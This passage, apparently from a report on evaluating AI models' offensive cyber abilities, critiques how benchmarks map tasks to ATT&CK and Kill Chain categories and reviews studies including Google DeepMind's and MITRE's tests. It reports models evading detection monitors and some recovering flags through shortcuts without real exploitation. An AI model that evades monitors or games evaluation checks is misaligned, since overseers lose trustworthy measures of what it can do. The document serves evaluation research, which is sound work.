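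The last kind of work is turning access into money. Lockheed Martin's final phase does not cover what the attacker does with the proceeds. Pols's Objectives phase covers a sale, but also a ransom, a laundered payment and the publication of a politician's emails, so it would be a very broad category to test.

ATT&CK covers more of this than its list of tactics suggests. MITRE's Financial Theft technique includes extortion, fraud and the theft of cryptocurrency. Laundering and selling appear only in the examples, where the entry on the group Kimsuky mentions laundered cryptocurrency and the one on VOID MANTICORE mentions sold data. The technique's definition refers to gain "at the expense of the availability of these resources for victims", so selling the customer records from A or B would not quite fit, because the company still has its own copy.

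MITRE has since acknowledged the gap, at least for fraud. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework (MITRE F3)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate catalogue for behaviour that ATT&CK does not describe. According to SecurityWeek, it adds two tactics, Positioning (collecting and manipulating data after a compromise to prepare the next move) and Monetization (converting the attacker's gains into usable value). MITRE's stated reason is that success in fraud "depends on moving and extracting value, not just gaining access".

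The new catalogue fills only part of the gap. Its first version concentrates on fraud against banks, and Bergeron and colleagues include a technique only if the institution can see its effects during the incident. That rule is sensible for a bank's investigators, but it would probably exclude the sale of customer records on a criminal forum, which the company might never see. The catalogue also redefines several tactics it shares with ATT&CK, including Initial Access and Execution, so an evaluator who borrowed its Monetization tactic would need to keep scores from the two frameworks separate.

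## Turning a defender's category into a test

ATT&CK's Credential Access category covers both reading a password from an unprotected file and intercepting one on a busy network. A defender who learns of either theft knows to reset the password and find out where else it works. An evaluator testing whether a model can steal passwords has to specify the method, because the two methods have little in common except the result.

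The problem is one of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as how far a benchmark score supports claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators can't directly observe skill at credential access either, so they infer it from seeing a model complete certain tasks.

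Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the articles defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 61% of cases the ability combined several others, and the paper recommends measuring each component separately. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample came from academic conferences, so it excludes many of the cyber tests that companies and institutes publish themselves.

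Tests of AI attackers have a similar weakness. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 18 testbeds. Researchers typically mapped their tasks to a scheme such as ATT&CK, but none showed how much of the field those tasks covered. A benchmark can therefore be accurately labelled Credential Access while testing only a small part of that category.

### One goal, several skills

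ATT&CK's tactics are goals, while a test exercises skills. One skill, such as exploiting software flaws, can therefore raise a model's scores in several tactics. A single goal can also require very different skills.

In a real example, *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tested six AI systems on 14 deliberately vulnerable machines, mostly from training platforms. Each machine had between 8 and 22 subtasks, for a total of 204. Three systems were the chatbots GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other three, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, were agents that combined several components running on GPT-4. These models are now old, but how the researchers chose and grouped the subtasks is still instructive.

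The tasks were designed to cover an attack from beginning to end and to increase in complexity, with ATT&CK as a guide. The main measure was the share of subtasks completed. People sometimes had to intervene, so the scores don't describe models working entirely alone. The evaluation also recorded how often this happened and which attempts failed.

The paper says that its tasks map to seven ATT&CK tactics. Only one of the seven headings, Reconnaissance, is the name of a tactic.

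| Heading in the study | What it names | GPT-4's completion rate | Range across the six systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | A tactic | 100% | 63–100% |
| Credential attacks | A goal, close to Credential Access | 57% | 29–71% |
| Exploitation of known vulnerabilities | A skill | 70% | 23–80% |
| Post-exploitation | A stage | 82% | 36–82% |
| Man-in-the-middle (intercepting traffic) | A method | 0% | 0% |
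| Web exploitation | A kind of target | 100% | 50–100% |
| Active Directory (Microsoft's directory of a network's users and machines) | A kind of target | 100% | 50–100% |

Three of these headings involve stealing credentials. Under "credential attacks", the systems mainly had to guess or crack passwords. The interception task was to capture a login as it crossed the network, and the one Active Directory technique in the paper's overview is recovering stored credentials. All three would fit Credential Access, where GPT-4's scores of 57%, 0% and 100% would average 52%. Leaving out interception would raise the average to 79%.

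Even the 0% is hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues later gave the three agents a component that monitors the network for changes, and reported that this fixed the interception failure. The underlying model was the same, so the 0% was at least partly due to the scaffolding. The paper also doesn't define success for this heading, though it does for all the others.

There are two standard ways to check whether tasks under one label measure one ability. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces both checks to a 1955 psychology paper.

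The six systems' scores do poorly on this check. The credential-attack scores correlate at 0.96 with web exploitation (1 is a perfect correlation) but only at 0.60 with Active Directory attacks. A single credential-access ability should produce the opposite pattern. Six systems are far too few to settle the matter, particularly as four ran on GPT-4. An evaluator with results from thirty unrelated models could run the check properly.

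### Trivial and expert tasks under the same label

Four of the six systems scored 100% on Reconnaissance. To succeed, a system had to identify the open ports (numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections) that led to a way in. Defenders also use "reconnaissance" for very different tasks, such as choosing which company to attack or working out whom an employee would trust.

This breadth is harmless for a defender, who only needs the label to show what the attacker was trying to do. But when test results are reported under the same label, a perfect score on beginners' tasks can look like mastery of the category.

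Difficulty ratings are useful only if they are accurate. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the elite. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly from easy to hard, with 14% of the easy challenges solved, 15% of the medium and 17% of the hard. The results by level are much more informative than the total, but the boundary between medium and hard doesn't seem to match how difficult the challenges are for these models.

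AISI bases its time horizons on measured human performance, which is a firmer basis than a prediction. It also specifies a reliability level and a limit on tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each estimate. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability, given 2.5 million tokens, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

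Even where human time misjudges what a model will find hard, it gives two evaluators who disagree about a task something to measure.

### Where a task begins and ends

A claim that a model "achieves Exfiltration" could describe different tests. The evaluator may have given the model a file and an open connection to the outside, so that it only had to send the file. Or the model may have had to get 40,000 records past a limit on outgoing traffic. The tactic's name also doesn't specify whether the test ends when the first record leaves or the last. An investigator can leave these limits undefined because the incident already has a beginning and an end.

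Happe and Cito found that researchers had no common understanding of what a subtask is. All the testbeds recorded whether the system completed the whole task, but only six tracked the intermediate steps. Some compared the system's commands with a list prepared in advance, which can fail a model for using a newer version of the expected tool. In an optional mode of Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks, the model answers a question at each stage, such as which files contain the account credentials. But the questions also give the model hints about what to look for, which changes the performance being measured.

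Happe and Cito recommend defining a subtask by its expected result. They also want evaluators to state what must be true before a model can attempt the subtask, and which other subtasks become possible once it is completed.

Huang and colleagues ran their subtasks in sequence, so what a system learned early affected what it could do later. This is realistic, but it makes the separate scores harder to interpret. A system may do badly at post-exploitation because it missed something during reconnaissance.

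When AISI tested the security of its own research platform, it stated that the imagined attacker could already run commands on a developer's virtual machine, with an ordinary researcher's level of access. The attacker's goals were to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or take credentials out. Because AISI stated this starting point, readers can tell that the test did not cover how an outsider would first get access.

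### Hiding when nobody is looking

Stealth and Defense Impairment depend on a defender more than any other tactics do. On a cyber range with no monitoring, a model that would have set off many alarms gets the same score as one that would have set off none.

A monitored range raises a further problem because defenders differ in how well they respond. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that the US agency CISA gained initial access to both targets of a simulated attack, a water utility and a government organisation. The utility quickly isolated the intrusion, but the government organisation failed to act on its alerts. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) adds that CISA's team used the same playbook at both. Staff at the utility disconnected affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government organisation,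 thousands of false alarms buried the real ones.

If the attacker had been an AI model, the same behaviour would have counted as poor stealth at one site and excellent at the other. The evaluator therefore has to describe the defender as carefully as the target. Automated monitoring with fixed settings is less realistic than a human team, but another evaluator can reproduce it. A test of Defense Impairment also needs a working security tool to disable and a check that the tool has stopped reporting.

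None of the 18 testbeds that Happe and Cito reviewed set an attacker against a defender. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* says AISI is building evaluations with active defences, though AISI's Zero Energy range had none.

Evasion is worth scoring separately because an overall average can hide how little it has improved. In Irregular's single-skill challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, up from 51%.

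### What a test has to specify

A label becomes a test once the evaluator has fixed six things:

- the starting access and the information the model receives
- the goal state
- an automatic check for success
- the tools and budget
- whether defenders are present, and what they do
- the difficulty, as measured by human performance

Success is hard to check even in capture-the-flag tasks, because a model can recover the flag without exploiting the target. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags came with evidence that the model had exploited the target before the flag appeared. In other cases the model had, for example, read an exposed flag or remembered a published solution.

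Human reviewers concluded that the models had worked out 115 of the 127 flags that first appeared in the models' reasoning, so not all of the remainder was cheating. But counting only the flags backed by an observed attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. It also changed the models' ranking, and the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60.

A keyword search did not separate the two kinds of success, flagging 28% of the well-supported solutions and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious. Milner and colleagues instead had two AI judges read the records. Security researchers who rechecked a sample agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the model had not demonstrated an exploit.

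Evaluators can prevent some of this in advance. Happe and Cito suggest randomising names, passwords and file locations, so that a model cannot succeed by remembering an earlier version of the task.

Budget matters because a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt at $3. AISI allowed 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, 40 times the limit it used for its February time-horizon estimate, and Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), comparability "hinges on matched settings".

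The number of attempts is also part of the budget. Happe and Cito recommend running each test at least five times, while the studies they reviewed ran each test between one and six times. Five attempts are enough to notice a model that usually succeeds, but a model that succeeds one time in five will fail all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so five failures are weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

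### Credential Access at three levels

The following test is invented. It covers one part of Credential Access, recovering a password stored on a machine that the attacker already controls.

At every level, the model starts with an ordinary user's access to one simulated machine and is told the name of a test account. The goal is to submit a working password for that account. A program tests the submitted password by logging in. The password changes with every attempt, and a second check uses the record to confirm that the model obtained it from the machine. The model has a standard set of security tools, 5 million tokens and ten attempts.

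| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | The password is in a file that any user can read | The machine stores the password only in protected form | Several protected passwords, most of them out of date |
| Defenders | None | None | One set of attempts without monitoring, and one with software that ends the attempt after an alert |
| Human performance | IT staff take 10 minutes | Professional testers take 2 hours | Experts take 12 hours, and half of them fail |

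The last row determines the level. If IT staff solved the second task in ten minutes, it would belong in Level 1, whatever its designer intended. Because people differ, the evaluator should also report how many people took part and what experience they had.

Running Level 3 both with and without monitoring tests whether a model can recover the password separately from whether it can do so undetected. A single monitored test would record a model that can recover the password only without monitoring as a failure.

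Even with all three levels, the test does not cover intercepting passwords, guessing them at a login page or persuading someone to reveal one. The result should therefore appear as "recovering stored passwords" under the wider heading of Credential Access.

### Two models that change places

Suppose two models take many tasks of this kind. Model P passes 90% at Level 1, 50% at Level 2 and 10% at Level 3. Model Q does worse on the easy tasks but better on the harder ones, passing 70%, 60% and 30%. Three evaluators each build a suite of 30 tasks and report one score for Credential Access.

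| Suite | Tasks at Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | 24, 3, 3 | 78% | 65% |
| Even | 10, 10, 10 | 50% | 53% |
| Mostly hard | 3, 3, 24 | 22% | 37% |

Model P's score ranges from 22% to 78% depending on the suite, even though its capabilities don't change. Which model looks more capable also depends on the suite. All three evaluators could accurately describe their work as a 30-task test of Credential Access.

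In practice, the mix often depends on what is available. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, the use of readily available material. In security, that material is often practice machines built for students. Happe and Cito describe one such machine that had several weaknesses, but models always took the same easy routes. The researchers later built a separate machine for each type of weakness.

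Reporting each level separately avoids the problem. An evaluator who needs a single figure can choose the weights before running the test and publish them with the result.

### Why keep the defenders' categories?

Evaluators could group tasks by skill instead of by defenders' categories. The scores would probably be easier to interpret, but fewer people could use them.

One reason to keep the categories is that defenders already know them. A Portland State University course page points out that without a common language, one analyst's "lateral movement" is another's "network pivot", and nobody can connect their findings. AI evaluators have much the same problem with the word "subtask". Even a common vocabulary needs careful use, though. Huang and colleagues list the scripting tool PowerShell as T1059.004, but its ATT&CK number is T1059.001, so anyone who looked up their reference would find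 a different sub-technique.

The categories also lead to countermeasures, because MITRE's companion catalogue, D3FEND, links defensive methods to the ATT&CK techniques they counter. For the theft of passwords stored by the operating system, Portland State's page lists examples such as analysing user behaviour and strengthening the protection of credentials. A company that learns that cheap models have become good at this technique can look up defences against it. A score labelled only "Credential Access" would help much less, because D3FEND's links are to individual techniques.

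Finally, shared labels let evaluators compare test results with real incidents. If models improve sharply at a technique, defenders have more reason to worry when many known groups use it than when it is rare. Gaps in ATT&CK's public reports limit this comparison, but evaluators with a private set of skill categories would have to translate them into ATT&CK's terms before making the comparison.

Evaluators can use both arrangements by labelling each task with a tactic, a technique and an ATT&CK version, then adding a tag for the skill involved, as Google DeepMind does with its own skill groups. They can then sort the same results either way. A bank would look under Credential Access to find the interception task that all six systems failed, while an agent's developer would find it among the tasks that require reacting to a changing network.

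## Google DeepMind's tests built on the seven phases

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out what is probably the fullest published attempt to test an AI model across Lockheed Martin's seven phases. They asked how much cheaper AI makes each phase, to help defenders see which parts of an attack to worry about. Others have since borrowed from their work, including the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which adapts their diagram of an attack.

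### Why cost?

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main cyber risk from AI is that it could sharply reduce the money, time, labour and expertise needed for phases of an attack that used to require a lot of them, and make attacks easier to repeat against many targets. For example, finding a zero-day vulnerability can take experts months, which puts it out of reach for most criminals. If AI did most of that work, many more attackers could find such vulnerabilities.

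Suppose an intrusion costs the attacker $100,000, including $50,000 for weaponization and $5,000 for installation. A model that halves the cost of weaponization saves the attacker $25,000, while one that eliminates the cost of installation saves only $5,000. An evaluator with time for only one set of tests should therefore test weaponization.

This reasoning suits an attacker who can already complete every phase and wants to spend less. It works less well for a novice. Someone who has bought an exploit but doesn't know how to install a backdoor may gain more from help with the $5,000 phase than with the $50,000 one. The paper's idea of a bottleneck covers both attackers, since it includes any stage that is a serious hurdle, but adding up costs would only account for the skilled one.

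### From recorded misuse to a score

The method has four stages. Evaluators choose a representative set of attacks, find the bottlenecks in each, write tests for those bottlenecks, and combine the results into an estimate of how far AI lowers the attacker's costs.

Rodriguez and colleagues compare the set of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. They chose the attacks using Google Threat Intelligence Group's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with expert advice and public incident reports. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

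The recorded attempts are a biased sample. The paper describes the data as Gemini activity linked to known advanced persistent threats, from more than 20 countries. The data therefore leave out attackers who used another company's model and any whom Google did not recognise. A request also shows only what an attacker wanted help with, not whether the help was useful.

The paper refers to seven types of attack, but its descriptions and its chart of possible cost reductions cover six: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting communications), SQL injection and zero-day attacks. These types overlap a lot. The third email that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009 would fit three of them, because it was a phishing email that carried malware and used a zero-day exploit. Intrusion B, which began with a stolen password, fits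 none unless the password came from phishing or a man-in-the-middle attack.

For each type of attack, the paper's appendix lists bottlenecks and ways AI might ease them. The bottlenecks in a zero-day attack include discovering a flaw, writing a reliable exploit and using it before the vendor issues a patch. The phishing list covers gathering information about the target, creating the malicious payload and sending it. Those steps make up most of the attack before anyone opens the email, so the list does little to narrow down what to test.

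Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a more concrete way to find the expensive phases. Staff divided more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years into Lockheed Martin's seven phases. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and staff estimated how much of it AI could foreseeably automate.

Estimates from one or two people could be far off, particularly for an attack whose budget is unknown. A set of famous successful attacks also gives little evidence of the phase at which most attackers give up. Researchers have yet to build a much better evidence base, and the July 2026 research agenda *AI Security Priorities* still lists bottleneck analysis and a structured dataset of past operations among its suggested projects.

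For the third stage, Rodriguez and colleagues worked with outside organisations to write 50 new capture-the-flag tasks. They avoided public puzzles so that a model could not succeed by remembering a solution. Some tasks tested whether the model could find and exploit a vulnerability, some whether it could avoid detection, and others whether it could attack a simulated network of several machines.

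Google DeepMind limited each vulnerability task to a single service, machine, protocol or application, partly to stop the model from getting in another way, such as with stolen credentials. This is a good way to isolate skill at exploitation, but it also prevents a model from using intrusion B's much simpler approach on these tasks.

The fourth stage was supposed to produce a "cost differential score" that gave more weight to common or critical attacks. The paper gives success rates and a chart of the phases in which current models might lower costs, but it does not report the score.

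To convert a success rate into a cost, an evaluator needs more information, including how long the task takes someone without AI and the consequences of a failure. A model that succeeds one time in ten could be very useful to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but nearly useless if the first failure set off an alarm and the defenders disconnected the machine.

### Eleven tasks out of fifty

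The model tested was Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental. Later models are far more capable, so its scores are now of historical interest. It could run one command at a time, up to 30 per attempt. An attempt succeeded if the flag appeared in a command, in the command's output or in the model's own text.

| Difficulty | What the tasks require | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | Following simple instructions | 2 of 2 |
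| Easy | Exploiting common weaknesses that are not well hidden | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | Several steps, such as combining vulnerabilities | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | Several kinds of insight and a difficult implementation | 1 of 12 |

One version of the paper gives the total as 12, with six easy tasks solved and no hard ones. But its table of successes lists four easy tasks, four medium and one hard, which makes 11 with the two strawman tasks.

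A task counted as solved if the model succeeded even once, but the model's success rate varied widely by task. It exploited a known flaw in a web server package in 66% of attempts but completed one of the evasion tasks in only 5%. Across all 1,270 attempts, it succeeded 209 times, or 16%.

That 16% is higher than the average success rate per task. The published reliabilities would average less than 10% across the 50 tasks even if the model never failed a strawman task. Some of the tasks it could do must therefore have had more attempts than others, which raised the overall figure.

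The paper also reports the percentage of tasks solved for each of four skills, but not the number of tasks in each. If every task belongs to exactly one skill, only one division of the 50 tasks among the skills fits both the percentages and the 11 successes.

| Skill | Reported rate | Tasks this implies | Rate with one more task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% | 6 of 15 | 47% |
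| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 | 40% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 | 22% |
| Vulnerability exploitation | 6.25% | 1 of 16 | 12.5% |

The rates for reconnaissance (11.11%) and exploitation (6.25%) each rest on one solved task, so one more success would double either rate, and reporting them to two decimal places makes them look far more precise than they are. The gap between operational security and exploitation is harder to attribute to chance, but the tasks in those two categories differed in more than the skill they tested.

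### How well could the model hide?

Six of the nine successes that the paper names are evasion tasks. In each one, the model had to avoid detection by a monitoring system while it either searched a large file system for the flag or encrypted one. The model could see how the detection worked in some of these tasks but not in others.

| Job and type of detection | Successful attempts when the model could see the method | When it could not |
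|---|---|---|
| Searching, with monitoring of running processes | 50% | 5% |
| Encrypting, with monitoring of running processes | 44% | 10% |
| Searching, with the security product Wazuh | 10% | 10% |

The model did fairly well against process monitoring only when it could see what it had to avoid. A real attacker may learn which security product a company uses, but will rarely know its full setup. The rates of 5% and 10% therefore probably better indicate how well this model could have hidden in an unfamiliar network.

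The high score for operational security may also have had little to do with stealth. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the model often gave command-line tools the wrong options or invented parameters, and that longer command sequences gave it more chances for such mistakes. They suggest that it did better on operational security partly because those tasks usually needed shorter sequences. If so, a model that stopped making syntax errors could improve greatly at exploitation without learning anything new about vulnerabilities.

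The other common failure was poor strategy. The model fell back on generic attacks or kept trying slight variations of something that had already failed. None of the seven phases covers choosing a new approach, so sorting the results by phase would not reveal this problem. The researchers found it by examining how the attempts failed.

### Tasks in unexpected phases

Rodriguez and colleagues used the seven phases in two tables, one for the recorded misuse and one for their own tasks. Both tables show that the phases are hard to apply.

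The misuse table combines delivery and exploitation in one row, which puts writing more persuasive fraudulent emails alongside breaking into routers, though these take very different skills. It also splits similar requests between rows. Research into publicly reported vulnerabilities falls under reconnaissance, while research into vulnerabilities in a Windows remote-management protocol falls under delivery and exploitation. Reverse engineering of security software appears in both rows.

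Part of the difficulty is that it is hard to tell from a chatbot request how far an attacker has got in an intrusion. One entry under command and control concerns a character-encoding problem in a file-sharing program. An attacker could have that problem at several points in an intrusion, and so could someone with no criminal intentions.

The second table places 32 sample tasks under the seven phases, and the remaining 18 tasks are variants of these. Many samples share names with ATT&CK techniques, so readers can compare their placement with both frameworks.

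| Technique | Phase in the paper | ATT&CK tactic | Closest phase under Lockheed Martin's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | Weaponization | Initial Access | Exploitation |
| Valid Accounts | Weaponization | Initial Access, among others | None |
| Exploitation for Privilege Escalation | Delivery | Privilege Escalation | Actions on Objectives |
| Exploitation of Remote Services | Installation | Lateral Movement | Actions on Objectives |
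| Kerberoasting (recovering service-account passwords in a Windows network) | Exploitation | Credential Access | Actions on Objectives |

Some of these choices may make sense within a particular attack. For instance, an attacker could break into a public website as preparation for infecting its visitors. But the table does not explain the choices, and another evaluator would probably arrange the same tasks differently. Moving the first two techniques elsewhere would leave Weaponization with only two of its four sample tasks.

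All four samples under Actions on Objectives involve removing data, so a high score there would not show whether a model can carry out other activities in that phase, such as sabotage or lateral movement.

The model's 40% is also weak evidence about installation and command and control, the later phases where the paper says operational security matters most. None of the named successes involves keeping access to a machine or running a hidden communication channel, and searching and encrypting files would fit better under Actions on Objectives. The paper nevertheless concludes that the model was "moderately effective" at helping attackers keep access and reach their goals undetected.

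### What the phases were good for

The phases worked well as a checklist. Each has at least three sample tasks, and exploitation has the most, with eight. Evaluators who started from popular hacking puzzles might easily have written no tasks for installation or command and control.

Going through a whole attack also helped Rodriguez and colleagues notice that evasion and persistence had been neglected. Lockheed Martin's phases were only part of the reason, because evasion had a category in ATT&CK but not in the Cyber Kill Chain. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) name ATT&CK as one of the frameworks they adapted and add that the established frameworks were not designed for attackers who use AI.

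The other benefit is that the results can guide defence. If a model becomes good at command and control, for example, a company can review its monitoring of outgoing traffic. Rodriguez and colleagues also suggest that red teams use the results to imitate attackers who have AI. Their example is APT42, an Iranian state-backed group that relies on elaborate social engineering. A red team would start from the group's known methods and add AI help in the phases where tests show that AI reduces the resources an attacker needs.

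Defenders could test their own measures in the same way, by checking how much more effort each one demands of an attacker who uses AI. This is a sensible use of the phases if the tests support the claim about each phase. If a company spent more on detecting hidden communication channels because of the 40% figure, it would be relying on tests that measured something else.

Phases are less useful to a developer deciding whether a model should answer a particular request, because the same request can serve several phases. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) rates requests on criteria that include how far the request would advance an attack and how much skill it involves, and does not use bottlenecks.

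### Eleven hard tasks, then none of thirteen

By November 2025, Google DeepMind was still using the seven phases to estimate what attacks cost, but it grouped its tests by four skills: reconnaissance, tool development, tool usage and operational security. This avoids having to decide whether a task belongs to delivery or exploitation. Someone still has to judge how much a better score in tool development lowers the cost of weaponization.

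Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard tasks in the original set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models and one for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It took an unintended shortcut on two of the 11. Experts read the records, judged that it could probably have solved both as intended, and counted them as solved.

The improvement since Gemini 2.0 Flash is real but hard to measure exactly, because the test conditions changed. The newer model could search the web and run Python scripts, and it had 10 to 200 attempts at each task, only one of which had to succeed. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would solve a task about 18% of the time with 10 attempts and about 98% of the time with 200.

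Google DeepMind had expected the original tasks, most of which tested one bottleneck at a time, to become too easy for its models. It therefore commissioned a second set that simulates complete attacks. A task might require reconnaissance, an exploit, exploration of the network and then another exploit. The new set also covers all seven types of attack from the 2025 paper. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new tasks.

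Gemini 3 Pro's results on the 11 hard tasks put it past the company's alert threshold, a warning that a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability. But its results on the 13 complete attacks helped persuade the company that the model had not reached that level. The company would have had much less reason to think so if it had tested only separate bottlenecks.

Scores for separate phases can also make a model look less capable than it is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates in two ways how likely an AI system is to complete a takeover of a company's network. Multiplying the chances of success at each phase gives 0.084, while evidence from full attempts on a cyber range gives 0.60, about seven times as high. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy and uses the higher figure to estimate harm. Some of the gap may exist because the phase estimates come from a 2025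 source and the range result reflects a 2026 model.

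## Benchmarks and risk models built on ATT&amp;CK tactics

Google DeepMind built its tests on Lockheed Martin's seven phases. Evaluators who start from ATT&CK get about twice as many categories, along with descriptions of hundreds of techniques to base tasks on. They still have to write the tasks and decide how one leads to another. To estimate risk, they also need to know how many attackers there are and how much damage each attack does.

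### MITRE's own benchmarks

MITRE began work on OCCULT, its framework for evaluating AI attackers, in spring 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne (2024), in *What Lies Beneath the Surface*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, describe each test along three dimensions:

- **Capability area:** the part of an attack that the test covers.
- **Use case:** the model's role, such as answering a human attacker's questions, sharing control of an operation with other software, or acting alone.
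- **Reasoning power:** how much planning and adjustment the test demands.

ATT&CK helps only with the capability area. Adding the use case is valuable because an AI that explains lateral movement to a criminal would otherwise get the same label as one that carries it out alone.

The MITRE team built three benchmarks to demonstrate the approach.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Role | Reasoning power | Measure |
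|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACTL | Answers multiple-choice questions about an attack scenario | Assistant | Low | Correct answers |
| BloodHound Equivalency | Looks for attack paths in a directory of a network's users and machines | Assistant | Low | Overlap with the answers of BloodHound, an existing tool |
| CyberLayer | Chooses actions in a simulated network | Shares control | Medium | Actions needed to reach a goal |

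A red-team expert wrote the TACTL questions, and details such as usernames change between runs so that a model cannot memorise the answers. One scenario, Ground to Crown, covers all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. In 2024, the models tested averaged 70% on it and did badly on questions about guessing passwords. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter et al., 2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 was the first model to answer more than 90% of TACTL questions correctly.

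Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% on a 183-question version of the test and GPT-4o scored 85.2%, though both models are now old. Ground to Crown has 30 questions for 44 techniques, so some questions must count towards more than one technique. A wrong answer to one of these can lower a model's score on several techniques without showing which one it misunderstood.

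In the BloodHound test, the model receives 12 standard queries in ordinary language, such as a request for the groups that important accounts belong to, and its answers are scored against BloodHound's own. Llama 3.1 405B found 52.5% of the high-value targets, according to Cyber Security News. A model with a perfect score would not add much to the threat, because attackers already have BloodHound. A model that found a path BloodHound had missed would be more worrying, but the test would give it no credit.

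CyberLayer offers the model more than 60 actions based on real tools and records every event. In one scenario, the model has to move from one machine to another. Llama 3.1 70B needed 8 steps and left 32 traces that a defender could find, while Command R+ needed 34 steps and left 200. Command R+ left about six times as many traces in total but only about one and a half times as many per step (5.9 against 4), so most of the difference came from needing more steps.

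Recording only whether the models achieved Lateral Movement would have given both the same result. Counting traces also makes a separate Stealth task unnecessary, since a model can be quiet or noisy while pursuing any tactic. In this scenario, all the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators did.

### One challenge for each tactic

*Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) follows ATT&CK more literally. It has 15 new challenges, each written for a particular technique and solved by finding a flag. The benchmark is based on ATT&CK version 15.1, which had 202 techniques under 14 tactics, and was meant to include at least one challenge for every tactic.

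Whether they succeeded depends on which of their labels one uses, because the overview lists two challenges under tactics that don't match their technique numbers in the results.

| Challenge | Tactic in the overview | Technique in the results | That technique's tactic in ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a program so that a checker accepts it | Defense Evasion | T1587, Develop Capabilities | Resource Development |
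| Extract the flag from a program that asks for a password | Privilege Escalation | T1552, Unsecured Credentials | Credential Access |

Going by the overview, 3CB has no challenge for Resource Development. Going by the technique numbers, it covers all 14 tactics.

3CB stays small by having one challenge for most tactics, but each of those challenges then has to represent a whole tactic. In the Initial Access challenge, the simulated target opens every link it receives by email, so the model does not have to persuade anyone. The survey *LLM agents security duality* lists GPT-4o's 73% success rate and 100% coverage as the best result on 3CB. The challenges test about 7% of the techniques in ATT&CK version 15.1, but a reader could easily take the 100% figure to mean full coverage of ATT&CK.

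The designers withheld the four hardest challenges so that nobody could use them to train attacking models, and so that some unseen tests would remain if models trained on the others. This is a sensible precaution, but the set is so small that the 11 public challenges now include none for Execution, Lateral Movement, or Command and Control.

The results also depended heavily on the format in which the model wrote its commands, which ATT&CK does not cover. GPT-4o completed 24.7 percentage points more of its attempts with XML than with JSON. The designers therefore tried several formats and prompts, and counted a model as capable of solving a challenge if any attempt succeeded. That is reasonable when estimating the worst case, since an attacker can also choose the best format. However, the number of attempts ranged from 10 to 228, so some models had far more chances at a challenge than others.

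Tactic labels may also need updating when ATT&CK changes. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) notes that version 19 of ATT&CK moved three of the paper's sixteen techniques out of Defense Evasion.

### Labelling existing puzzles

Evaluators can also start from existing puzzles and label them with ATT&CK techniques. *CRAKEN* (2025) uses labels from an earlier paper to break down an AI agent's results on a collection of capture-the-flag puzzles by technique. The collection has 36 puzzles for Exploitation for Client Execution but only 5 for File and Directory Discovery. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved 6 of the 36 and 2 of the 5.

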